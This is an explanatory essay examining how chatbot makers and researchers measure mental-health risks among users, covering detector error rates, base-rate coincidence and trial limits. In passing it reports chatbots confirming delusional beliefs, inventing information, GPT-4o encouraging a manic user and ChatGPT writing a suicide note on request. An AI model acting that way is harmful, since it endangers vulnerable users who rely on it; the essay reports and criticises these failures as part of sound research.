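Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, deliberately shows a banner with crisis lines when a conversation contains fiction centred on suicide, as well as when it contains possible suicidal thoughts. Anthropic says its crisis protocol also covers users who want to help somebody else. This makes sense for a banner, because showing a helpline to a novelist does little harm, but a count of the banners would overstate how many users are in danger. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement whether its percentages exclude novelists and worried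 relatives.

The estimates also miss people. Someone who is planning suicide but asks ChatGPT only for recipes does not appear in them at all.

The estimates also don't count harm. The 0.15% figure would be the same if ChatGPT had persuaded all of those users to call a friend. Some of them may have had few alternatives to a chatbot. An article from the University of Michigan describes an Anthropic study in which some users said they asked Claude for guidance because they couldn't afford professional help.

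### Users, messages, conversations or hours

The estimated share of users showing signs of psychosis is seven times the estimated share of messages showing them. Both estimates can be right, because one worrying message is enough for a person to be counted. The 1.8 million messages come to about three for each of the 560,000 people, while the average ChatGPT user sent about 22 messages of all kinds that week.

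An average of three messages each could hide a small group in serious trouble. If 1% of the 560,000 people sent 200 such messages each, they would account for more than 60% of the messages, and everyone else would have sent little more than one on average. A psychiatrist would worry most about that 1%, but neither of the company's percentages would reveal them.

Anthropic's researchers have used conversations as the denominator. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as a chatbot leading someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. One language model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

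Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations. This is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence, because the two figures count different things. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, whereas Anthropic's 0.076% counts conversations in which the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief or made information up. A psychotic user who got a sensible reply would therefore count in OpenAI's figure but not in Anthropic's, while a healthy user who got invented facts might count only in Anthropic's.

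The Anthropic study also found evidence that the distortion had taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations. The researchers checked moderate as well as severe conversations, so some of the 0.048% may come from the moderate ones. The figure therefore doesn't show that nearly two-thirds of the severe conversations, which made up 0.076% of the total, had this effect. The researchers reasonably regard 0.048% as a lower bound, because people who act on bad advice may never return to mention it. However, some of the apparent effects could be mistakes by the model that did the rating.

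About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of Claude's conversations. A company could therefore lower its overall percentage by attracting more programmers, without making any conversation safer.

Sharma and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality. The estimate assumes that its users discuss the same things as Claude's users. Few people use a companion chatbot for programming, so its rate could be much higher even with the same underlying model.

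Counting conversations also gives a two-line exchange the same weight as an all-night one. In an earlier study of Claude, Anthropic found that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. They could still take up a much larger share of the time people spend with Claude if these conversations last much longer than others.

If the danger grows with the amount of use, it makes sense to measure use in hours. In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers. On average they spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping (*OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, a Reuters story carried by Geo News, 2026).

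The average describes an ordinary teenager well, but the reported cases mostly involve very heavy use. Adam Raine spent almost four hours a day on ChatGPT before his death, according to The Daily Aus's report on his parents' lawsuit. An average below 15 minutes is consistent with many such users. If 2% of teenagers spent four hours a day on ChatGPT and the others spent ten minutes, the average would be 14.6 minutes, and the 2% would account for a third of all the time. It also matters whether OpenAI's 2% refers to a typical day or to anyone who ever had one long session.

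OpenAI already had reason to count heavy users separately. According to an article on the MIT Media Lab's website, a study by the lab and OpenAI had produced troubling findings about heavy users in March 2025. Safety researchers suggested encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea stalled for months. OpenAI's October 2025 percentages combine heavy users with light users and adults with minors, so the average could hide a high rate in one group.

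The company now shows break reminders. In nearly half of the teenage conversations where one appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. This is weak evidence that the reminders work, because many chats would have ended that soon anyway and there is no comparison with similar conversations that had no reminder.

### From a week to a year

OpenAI's percentages cover one week, while health statistics often cover a year. Converting a weekly percentage to a yearly one depends on whether the same people show signs week after week.

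Imagine 100,000 people who all use ChatGPT every week. At OpenAI's rate, 150 of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in any given week. If they are the same 150 people all year, the yearly share is 0.15%. If they are 150 new people every week, 7,800 people show signs during the year, or 7.8%. Between these extremes,

yearly share = weekly share × 52 ÷ average number of weeks in which an affected person shows signs.

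If affected people show signs in an average of four weeks a year, the yearly share is 1.95%; if they show signs in 12 weeks, it is 0.65%. For psychosis and mania, the same calculation gives a range of 0.07% to 3.6%. The average number of weeks probably differs among the three categories, since an attachment to a chatbot may last for months while a suicidal crisis can pass in days.

Many people use ChatGPT only now and then, so it has more users over a year than in any one week. Dividing by this larger number would lower the yearly share. OpenAI could replace the range with one number by counting the different accounts its system flagged over a year.

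The range is so wide that it is hard to compare ChatGPT's users with the general population. AJMC, a medical news outlet, cites a 2023 CDC survey in which about one in five American high-school students said they had considered attempting suicide. That is higher than even the 7.8%. But considering suicide is much more common than planning it, and OpenAI's figure covers users of all ages in many countries, so the survey can't show whether ChatGPT users are more or less suicidal than other people.

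Even a survey of suicidal planning among ChatGPT's own users wouldn't show how many of them tell ChatGPT about it, because people don't tell a chatbot everything they tell a survey. Suppose that 2% of users plan suicide in a given year. OpenAI would get its weekly figure of 0.15% if all of them wrote to ChatGPT about it in about four separate weeks each, but also if only a quarter of them ever mentioned it, in about 16 weeks each.

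### When the detector is wrong

Nobody can read 18 billion messages a week, so companies rely on software to detect the signs. Two numbers describe how well a detector works. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases it flags, and *specificity* is the share of everyone else it doesn't flag. The *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who are true cases, depends on both and on how common true cases are.

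In an invented example, 700 of a million users (0.07%) truly show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector correctly flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users (a specificity of 99.9%).

| | True signs | No true signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 999 | 1,629 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 998,301 | 998,371 |
| All users | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 1,629 flagged users, or 39%, are true cases. The detector wrongly flags one healthy user in a thousand, but there are so many healthy users that the false flags outnumber the true cases. A company that published the flagged share would report 0.16%, more than twice the true figure.

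Small changes in specificity have a large effect. At 99.99% specificity, the positive predictive value rises to 86% and the share of users flagged is close to the true share. At 99%, the positive predictive value falls to 6%, and the company would report that 1.1% of its users showed signs.

OpenAI described the same problem in a footnote, comparing its system to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The company accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. In its announcement, it did not give the system's sensitivity or positive predictive value, or say whether it had corrected the percentages for mistakes.

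Anyone who knew the error rates could make that correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

The false-positive rate is the share of people without signs whom the detector flags. If 0.07% is the uncorrected share of people flagged, a false-positive rate of 0.05% and a sensitivity of 90% would put the true share at only about 0.02%. The true share would instead be 0.14% if the detector raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases. So the published figure could be too high or too low, and readers can't tell which without the error rates.

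Heavy users may also trigger more false alarms. Suppose a detector reads each message separately and wrongly flags one in 10,000. Someone who sends 22 messages a week has about a 0.2% chance of a false alarm that week, but someone who sends 1,000 has a nearly 10% chance. Heavy users would then look more troubled than light users even if both groups were equally healthy. A detector that judges whole conversations, or needs several signs before it flags a person, would be less prone to this error.

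On the other hand, a detector's flags are more often correct in groups where true cases are common. If 1% of a group truly showed signs, about 90% of the people flagged by the detector in the table would be true cases. This is a good reason to report rates for high-risk groups separately.

Sharma and colleagues tested their detector, and its ratings on a four-step scale were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test, because a conversation that a human rated "moderate" and the model rated "severe" would pass. If there were five moderate conversations for every severe one, and the model rated one in ten of the moderate ones "severe", a third of its "severe" ratings would be wrong. The first filter also wrongly screened out a little over 10% of the conversations that should have gone on to the second model, which lowers the estimates.

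### The same conversations, two answers

In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (August 2026), McBain, Zhang and colleagues show how much the figures depend on the definition, even with the same conversations and software. They wanted to know why published figures differ so widely, and contrasted OpenAI's 0.01% of messages with a finding by the non-profit Common Sense Media that 72% of teenagers have used chatbots as "companions".

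The researchers, most of whom work at the research institute RAND, used a language model to score 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. It scored each conversation on how central mental health was, how much the person was seeking help, how much clinical language it contained and how severe the distress was. Under a narrow definition, which required a real person to be explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, 1,317 conversations (0.21%) counted. Under a broad definition, which included any conversation that touched on mental health, even in passing, 30,394 (4.90%) did.

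The abstract describes this as a study of adolescents, but the methods include no step to select them, so the percentages apply to everyone in the collection. People whose chats are in a public collection may also write about different things from people who expect privacy.

McBain and colleagues had two people read a random sample of 370 conversations and decide whether each was related to mental health, with a third person settling disagreements. Compared with their decisions, the software had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. That specificity means it wrongly flagged 5% of unrelated conversations. At that rate, if none of the 620,699 conversations had been about mental health, the software would still have flagged about 31,000 of them, slightly more than it found under the broad definition. False positives alone could therefore produce a figure of about 4.9%.

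The 4.90% may still be useful, because the 95% probably belongs to a different definition. According to the study, 67% of the software's flags in the sample of 370 conversations were correct. Together with the sensitivity and specificity, this implies that the human readers flagged about 10% of the sample and the software about 14%, or some 50 conversations. The broad definition, at 4.90%, would have flagged only about 18. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a gap in a random sample, so the readers were apparently using a looser definition than either published one.

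The accuracy of the 0.21% and 4.90% figures is therefore unknown. The paper's confidence intervals are narrow (4.84% to 4.95% for the broad definition), but they account only for sampling error, not for conversations the software misjudged.

Surveys of people give much higher figures than either of these, but they can both be right. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) found that a fifth of US adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice. If a fifth of users ask for such advice in one of every hundred conversations, and everyone has the same number of conversations, then 0.2% of all conversations will be about it. A company could truthfully describe such use as widespread or rare, depending on whether it counted users or conversations.

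McBain and colleagues recommend that future reports separate crises, clinical requests for help and broader emotional conversations. That would stop people from comparing a figure about emergencies with one about loneliness. Each category would still need its own denominator and error rates, since a detector that recognises talk of depression may be poor at recognising mania.

### Who can check the figures?

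The case for publishing such figures is that only the companies can produce them, since no outside researcher can draw a random sample of ChatGPT's private conversations. OpenAI says measuring these conversations helps it find where its models reply badly and see whether they improve. Sharma and colleagues say they published their results to raise awareness of worrying patterns and help designers build better assistants.

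Publishing usage figures can also bring a company bad publicity. OpenAI's numbers led to headlines about a million people in distress, which it would have avoided if it had never counted. Critics who treat every published figure as an admission of guilt give other companies a reason not to count.

Gizmodo was sceptical of OpenAI's motives, suggesting that the company had released the percentages to show how small they were. It accepted the number of weekly users only on the assumption that OpenAI had counted correctly. Jason Nagata, a UCSF professor quoted in an Arise News article, said that 0.07% is "quite significant" at the scale of a population. OpenAI described the same figure as "extremely rare", so the choice between a percentage and a headcount affects how alarming it seems.

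The more serious objection is that OpenAI wrote the definitions, ran the detector and chose what to release. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the estimates, though that doesn't make them wrong. The announcement gives no sample size or margin of error for the percentages. OpenAI called them an "initial analysis", said they might change materially, and warned that later measurements might not be comparable.

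If OpenAI announced next year that the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania had fallen to 0.05%, the cause might be that fewer users were ill, that OpenAI had tightened its definition, or that the mix of users had changed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people now use ChatGPT more often, for a wider range of tasks, and in more of the world. Someone who uses it daily has more chances to reveal a problem in a given week than someone who uses it once, so more frequent use would raise the share of users who show these signs, even if no one's health changed. The share of messages that show them would fall if most of the additional messages were about errands.

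For the same reason, the 2025 percentages are a poor guide to today's numbers. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* put ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion in October 2026. Taking 0.15% of that gives 1.8 million people, but this assumes that the new users resemble the old ones. OpenAI also recently reported a 39% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases on its GPT-5.5 Instant model, but that figure measures the quality of replies, not how many people need them.

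Anthropic's study is easier to repeat, because Sharma and colleagues published their instructions to the rating model. Other researchers can apply them to other conversations, but not to the original ones, which are private. Independence is a weakness here too, because the first two authors work for Anthropic and a Claude model rated conversations that other Claude models had mostly written.

Public collections of chatbot conversations, such as WildChat, offer a partial solution. For its earlier study of emotional conversations, Anthropic tested its definitions on WildChat and adjusted them until the model's labels matched those of human readers more than 80% of the time. If OpenAI ran its detector on the same collection and published which conversations it flagged, outsiders could count the mistakes and see how its definitions differ from Anthropic's. OpenAI could do this without revealing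 private conversations or waiting for a law that requires disclosure.

Outsiders can also write test conversations to see whether a company's system detects them. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The parents' accounts received no alerts. OpenAI replied that linking can take hours to become active and that the testers may have finished too early. Common Sense Media, which runs the institute, told Reuters that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations.

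The test is good evidence that parents shouldn't rely on getting a prompt alert. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's 0.15% is too low, because the company may need to be surer to alert a parent than to count a sign. Planted conversations could measure the missed cases directly if a company agreed to run them through the detector it uses for its estimates.

The October 2025 percentages have no baseline from the months when many of the reported delusions began. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. Sharma and colleagues examined past Claude conversations on which users had left feedback, and found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became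 more common, particularly after May 2025. If that rise is real, changes to ChatGPT can't fully explain what happened that year, but the people who leave feedback may also have changed. OpenAI could learn more by running its present detector on whatever conversations it still has from early 2025 and comparing the weeks before and after the April update.

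## How much of this would have happened anyway?

Some of ChatGPT's users would become psychotic or die by suicide even if the program had no effect on anyone's mental health. Among hundreds of millions of people, many do every year, and nearly all of those who use a chatbot weekly will have used it shortly beforehand. Nobody can say how many cases a chatbot caused without estimating how many would have occurred with a harmless one.

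### Expected coincidences

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of users by an official rate. The table uses the 1.2 billion ChatGPT users that OpenAI reported in October 2026. It assumes that all of them keep using ChatGPT for a year, that they have the same risks as the people the official rates cover, and that ChatGPT doesn't change those risks.

| Outcome | Rate per 100,000 a year | Expected in a year | Expected in a week |
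|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, at the world rate | 8.9 | 106,800 | 2,050 |
| Suicide, at the US rate | 14.1 | 169,200 | 3,250 |
| First episode of psychosis | 26.6 | 319,200 | 6,140 |

The world rate is the World Health Organization's (WHO) figure for 2021, which UN News (2025) reported. The US rate is for 2023 and comes from *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025). Most ChatGPT users live outside the United States, but the gap between the two rows shows how much the answer depends on who the users are.

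The psychosis rate is less certain. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of people aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). For 1.2 billion users, that interval is equivalent to 264,000 to 380,000 new cases a year. The real uncertainty is larger, because the studies disagreed far more than chance would explain and nearly four in five were European. The counting method also mattered, since studies using registers that cover a whole health system reported schizophrenia rates 2.5 times as high as studies that counted people when they first contacted a service.

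The three main collections of chatbot cases contain a little over 200 people, far fewer than the roughly 6,000 users expected to have a first episode of psychosis by coincidence each week.

Most of those 6,000 might have used ChatGPT only for things like recipes, whereas the reported cases usually involve long and intimate conversations. But even if only 1% of users have such conversations, and they are no more vulnerable than anyone else, about 1,070 of them would still die by suicide each year and about 3,200 would have a first episode of psychosis.

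Some writers have used this reasoning to dismiss the reports. *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense* (Masley, 2025) responds to an article about people who believed that ChatGPT was God. It starts from an estimate that 1 person in 444 is prone to religious delusions because of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. A billion chatbot users would then include about 2.25 million such people, compared with a guess of 10,000 who believed a chatbot was God.

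This shows that there are more than enough vulnerable people to account for the reported cases even if chatbots caused none of them, but it doesn't rule out that chatbots caused some. If chatbots had pushed 10,000 vulnerable people into delusions they would otherwise have avoided, those people would also be among the 2.25 million, and the calculation would be the same.

Many cases could therefore be coincidences, so a large number of them isn't enough to conclude that chatbots cause them. We also can't conclude that chatbots don't cause them, because nobody has counted all the cases among users. Finding far fewer than 319,200 in the collections doesn't suggest that chatbots are safe, any more than it suggests that they prevent psychosis.

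### Altman's 1,500 deaths a week

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did a similar calculation in an interview with Tucker Carlson in September 2025. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he started with 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, estimated that about 10% of the world uses ChatGPT, and arrived at 1,500 people a week who talk to ChatGPT and still die by suicide. He qualified this with "assuming this is right".

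Altman's inputs are about right. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* puts suicides worldwide at 727,000 in 2021, or about 14,000 a week, which would make his answer 1,400. A tenth of the world's population is close to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI announced the following month.

Altman calculated how many users would die if they died at the same rate as everyone else. He described no attempt to match deaths to accounts, so the result would be 1,500 whether ChatGPT was harmless or not. Anyone who quotes it as the number of people ChatGPT kills has misread it. So has anyone who quotes it as evidence that ChatGPT's users are no worse off than other people, because the calculation assumes that.

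Altman also said of these people, "They probably talked about it." Fortune (2025) likewise reported that about 1,500 people with suicidal thoughts may have spoken to the system. That requires a second assumption, which is much less well supported because some people planning suicide never mention it to a chatbot. If a quarter of the 1,500 mentioned it, that would be 375 people a week.

Altman regretted that ChatGPT "probably didn't save their lives" and that it might have said something better. He was comparing ChatGPT with a better version of itself, whereas excess risk is measured against having no chatbot at all. A chatbot could therefore miss hundreds of chances to help each week without increasing anyone's risk.

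### A survey of readers' friends

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to measure the rate of AI-associated psychosis directly. For Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he asked readers to take a survey without telling them its subject, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to respond. The main question was whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of "AI psychosis". Of the 4,156 respondents, about 1.7% said yes, and together they reported 77 cases.

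Alexander assumed each respondent had 50 relatives and co-workers in addition to the 100 friends, or 150 people each and 623,400 in all. Dividing that total by 77 gives about 1 case in 8,000 people, which he rounded to 1 in 10,000. He treated this as a yearly rate because chatbots had been popular for "a year or so".

He then read the descriptions of the cases. Of the 66 that were clear enough to classify, six did not seem psychotic. The other 60 fell into four groups:

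| What the respondent described | Cases |
|---|---|
| A psychotic illness that existed before the chatbot use | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor such as drug use | 19 |
| No risk factor, and odd new beliefs but not clear psychosis | 16 |
| No risk factor, and now fully psychotic | 6 |

Counting only the last group, a tenth of the cases, gave Alexander a strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year.

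To check the survey's method, Alexander also asked how many people close to the respondents were identical twins or were called Michael. The answers implied rates near the true ones (0.3% against 0.4% for twins, and 1.2% against 1.3% for Michaels). This is good evidence that 150 is a sensible number of people to assume per respondent, but not that respondents can spot psychosis, since people who know their friends' names may not know about their delusions. Alexander accepts that his figure covers only illness severe enough for friends to notice.

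ChatGPT was nearly three years old by then, and if the cases had built up over two years, the yearly rate would be half as high. The strict estimate is based on six people, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about a third to twice the estimate. The denominator also includes friends who never used a chatbot, so the rate among users would be higher. Alexander fairly calls the result an order-of-magnitude estimate, and for a long time nobody else had offered one.

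Whether the chatbot caused any of these cases is a separate question. At the ordinary rate of 26.6 per 100,000, about 166 of the 623,400 people would have had a first episode of psychosis in a year anyway. If just 4% of those 166 had been talking to a chatbot in a way that a friend noticed, coincidence would account for all six strict cases. The friend would probably have blamed the chatbot, especially in a year when newspapers ran many such stories.

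If the chatbot caused all the strict cases, it would have added 1 case per 100,000 people to a normal rate of 26.6, an increase of about 4%. Increases that small are very hard to find by other methods.

### What coincidence does not explain

GPT-4o told a manic man that he was "expanding", and ChatGPT wrote Sophie Rottenberg a suicide note on her third request. Coincidence can explain why a user became ill in a particular week, but not why a chatbot gave these replies. The replies were faults in the product, and a company has reason to fix them even if no one can show that they changed what happened.

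The content of conversations could also help test whether users' deaths would have happened anyway. Suppose a chatbot encourages 5% of suicidal users and discourages the rest. If its words make no difference, about 5% of those who later die should have received encouragement. If the figure were 20%, encouragement would look dangerous. But the most determined users may push hardest for encouragement and already be at greater risk, which could also raise the figure.

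Official rates may be the wrong starting point, because chatbot users are not a random sample of the population. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect heavy users to be at higher risk. People with psychiatric diagnoses are more often lonely and isolated, which makes them likely to use chatbots longer and more often, and socially anxious people may prefer a companion that can't reject them. If people on the verge of psychosis are three times as likely as others to become heavy users, we should expect about three times as many coincidental cases among heavy users as official rates would suggest.

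Other differences make the expected number smaller. In the United States in 2023, men aged 75 and over died by suicide at a rate of 40.7 per 100,000, nearly three times the national rate. If few of them use chatbots, the expected rate among users is below the national rate. Suppose it is 10 per 100,000, and chatbots raise it to 12. Chatbots would then have raised the risk by a fifth, but an analyst who compared 12 with the national rate of 14 would conclude that they protect people.

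If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by even 1%, it would cause about 1,070 deaths a year, assuming its users would otherwise die by suicide at the world rate.

### Why national statistics could miss a real effect

If chatbots were causing many deaths, it seems reasonable to expect the national number of suicides to rise, but it has not risen in the United States. The number peaked at 49,476 in 2022, according to KFF's *Suicide Deaths*. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 48,824 suicides in 2024 and a provisional 48,789 in 2025, when many of the reported chatbot cases began.

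These figures are good evidence against a very large effect. Suppose that 100 million Americans use chatbots and would normally die by suicide at a rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, which is 14,000 deaths. If chatbots doubled their risk, there would be 14,000 more deaths a year, and the national total would rise by nearly 30%. A rise that large would be noticed unless something else prevented almost as many deaths.

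A small effect could go unnoticed in the yearly total. If chatbots raised the same people's risk by 1%, they would cause 140 deaths a year. But the number of deaths varies by chance from year to year even when the underlying risk stays the same. For independent events, the typical size of this variation (the standard deviation) is the square root of the expected number, or about 118 for 14,000 deaths. A count of 14,140 would therefore be unremarkable, since chance alone would move the total more than 118 away from 14,000 in about one year in three.

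In practice, death certificates don't record whether someone used a chatbot, so an analyst would have to find the 140 deaths in the national total of nearly 49,000, where chance variation is about 220. Real changes can be larger than that. The total fell by 652 between 2022 and 2024, and KFF thinks the reasons may include the new 988 crisis line and distance from the pandemic. A 5% excess among 100 million users would be 700 deaths, but an improvement of the same size could cancel that out and leave the total flat.

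Suicide attempts are more common than suicide deaths, so a change in their rate is less likely to be due to chance, but it could still have causes other than chatbots. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* (Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, 2026) reports 833,335 such visits at US hospitals from 2021 to 2025. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, suspected attempts made up 73.3 of every 10,000 emergency visits in 2024 and 78.9 in 2025, an increase of about 8%.

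That increase is weak evidence against chatbots, because the average monthly number of suspected attempts in this age group rose by only about 2%, from 3,225 to 3,295. Most of the 8% came from a fall in the number of teenagers who went to hospital for anything else. Someone could use the same data to argue that chatbots protect teenagers, because the proportion was still 21% lower in 2025 than in 2021. Meanwhile, it rose by 12% among people aged 65 and over, who are unlikely to be the heaviest users of chatbots. Singichetti and colleagues mention the pandemic's effects on social contact, bereavement and prevention campaigns as possible reasons for the different trends.

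Psychosis is harder to track than suicide. Since registers and clinics can produce such different rates for the same illness, a change in how a country records first episodes could easily hide a 4% increase or look like one.

### What a trial can rule out

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems, because chance decides who uses the chatbot and the two groups are otherwise alike, but its small size is a weakness. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) gave 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression either a therapy app built on a language model or a digital workbook with the same exercises. None of the 322 people assigned to the app reported a serious adverse event in six weeks.

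How reassuring that is depends on the number of people. If each person has a risk *p* of a serious event, the chance that none of *n* people has one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest risk that gives at least a 5% chance of no events is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 322 people, that is about 0.93%.

The trial is compatible with no risk at all and with a serious event in about 1 of every 107 people over six weeks. A risk of 1 in 10,000 would be more than 90 times smaller than the smallest risk the trial could exclude. Ruling out that risk would take about 30,000 people, with no serious events among them.

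Even the 0.93% is optimistic. By the sixth week, 17% of the app group were no longer answering the survey, and they might well include someone who had become seriously ill. The trial also excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others, frequent drug users, and anyone whose psychiatric medication had recently changed. The app had a safety system that looked for signs of crisis and checked the model's replies.

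The most important difference from the reported cases is the amount of use. People in the app group spent an average of 61 minutes with it over six weeks, while the girl in the London case said she would speak to her chatbot for five hours in a night. McFadyen and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the app, conclude that the app "safely" increases engagement. That conclusion is reasonable for an hour's use by people who were not in crisis, but it is almost no guide to heavy use of a general chatbot by people who are.

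Most trials would not record zero cases of a disease forever, so researchers usually plan to compare rates. The number of person-years they need in each group (one person-year is one person followed for a year) is roughly

7.85 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) ÷ (*r*₂ − *r*₁)²,

where *r*₁ is the yearly risk without the chatbot and *r*₂ the risk with it. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold for significance.

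For an illness with 30 new cases per 100,000 people a year, detecting a doubling takes about 80,000 person-years in each group. Researchers would then expect about 24 cases in the group without the chatbot and 48 in the group with it. A six-week trial would need nearly 700,000 people in each group to reach 80,000 person-years. Detecting a 30% increase, as in the imaginary country, takes about 670,000 person-years in each group, and detecting a 10% increase takes 5.5 million.

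No one is likely to run such a large trial, and researchers would also have to persuade half of the participants to avoid chatbots for a year. Trials are much better at measuring common outcomes such as loneliness, because every participant has a score.

### Averages near zero

In the best-known trial of that kind, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

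The trial found no significant difference between the assigned conditions, which were different ways of using ChatGPT, such as talking or typing to it. This doesn't show that ChatGPT had no effect on people, because everyone in the trial used it. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* points out that, without a group that didn't use ChatGPT, the researchers could not separate its effects from seasonal changes in mood.

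Fang and colleagues found that heavier use was associated with worse outcomes. McFadyen and colleagues found the reverse in their trial, where people who spent longer with their app or workbook improved faster. Neither study randomly assigned people to heavier or lighter use. Loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot more, and people who are starting to feel better may have more energy for therapy exercises.

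Dohnány and colleagues note that the bad outcomes in the research by OpenAI and MIT came from a subset of the most isolated participants. An average can hide such a group. If 900 of 1,000 people improve by one point on a loneliness scale and the other 100 worsen by nine points, the average change is zero. A researcher who reported only the average would miss both the mild benefit to most people and the serious harm to a tenth of them.

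If a product helps some people and harms others, the changes in their scores will usually be more spread out than in a comparison group. In the therapy app trial they were not. The standard deviation of the change in depression scores was 4.1 points with the app and 4.6 with the workbook, and for anxiety it was 3.9 and 4.1. This is modest evidence against a common hidden harm from this app, but a harm to one person in a thousand would not show up in the spread.

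Ordinary data cleaning can remove the people a safety analysis should look at first. For some secondary analyses, McFadyen and colleagues left out nine participants whose symptoms had changed by an extreme amount, reasoning that such changes were probably measurement errors. This is common practice and may well have been right, and the nine were split almost evenly between the groups. But someone whose mental health suddenly collapsed would also show an extreme change, so the same rule could exclude them.

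Small trials of companion chatbots have the same limits. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 participants and examined effects on their social lives. Even if all of them had used the chatbot and none had come to serious harm, a risk of up to 1.6% would still be possible under the rule of three.

Cohort studies, which follow people without assigning them to anything, can run for longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, twice. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people appeared to explain the link. This fits Laura Reiley's fear that a chatbot can replace other people.

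These surveys are weaker evidence of cause than a trial would be, because people whose friendships are already fading may turn to a chatbot and become unhappier for the same reason. A key question also changed between the surveys. Users picked one main purpose for using the chatbots in the first but rated several purposes separately in the second, which makes it harder to tell whose use had really changed. In the study of 3,843 adolescents mentioned earlier, by contrast, dependence on chatbots did not predict later distress. Both findings could be true if the effects differ between people, or between companion characters and general chatbots.

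*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025), a six-month cohort study, is also about loneliness and life satisfaction. It recommends presenting ChatGPT as a tool to assist people, not a substitute for human contact. The Vanderbilt cohort study is about psychosis, but it had no comparison group of similar people who did not use chatbots, so Bergson and colleagues could not estimate an excess risk.

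### Harm that chatbots may prevent

Excess risk is a net figure, so any lives that chatbots save also count. Altman told Carlson that he hears "all day" about lives ChatGPT has saved. Clinicians in Denmark recorded some constructive use among their patients, and Dohnány and colleagues mention reduced suicidal thinking among the benefits users have described.

The most cited evidence is a survey by Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. They questioned 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 30 of them (3%) credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. The survey can't show that 3% of all chatbot users have the same experience, which would be an enormous benefit. It included only people who were using Replika, so it missed anyone who had given it up because it made them feel worse, or who had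 died. It also had no comparison group, which matters because suicidal crises often pass, and people may credit whatever they were doing when one ended.

The argument from coincidence also applies to good outcomes. A student who believes that Replika saved their life and a mother who believes that ChatGPT contributed to her daughter's death are both making a claim about what would have happened without the chatbot. The student can at least describe their own thoughts at the time, but cannot know whether a friend, a crisis line or waiting another day would have had the same effect. Companies are also more likely to hear from grateful users than from those a chatbot failed most badly, because the latter have died.

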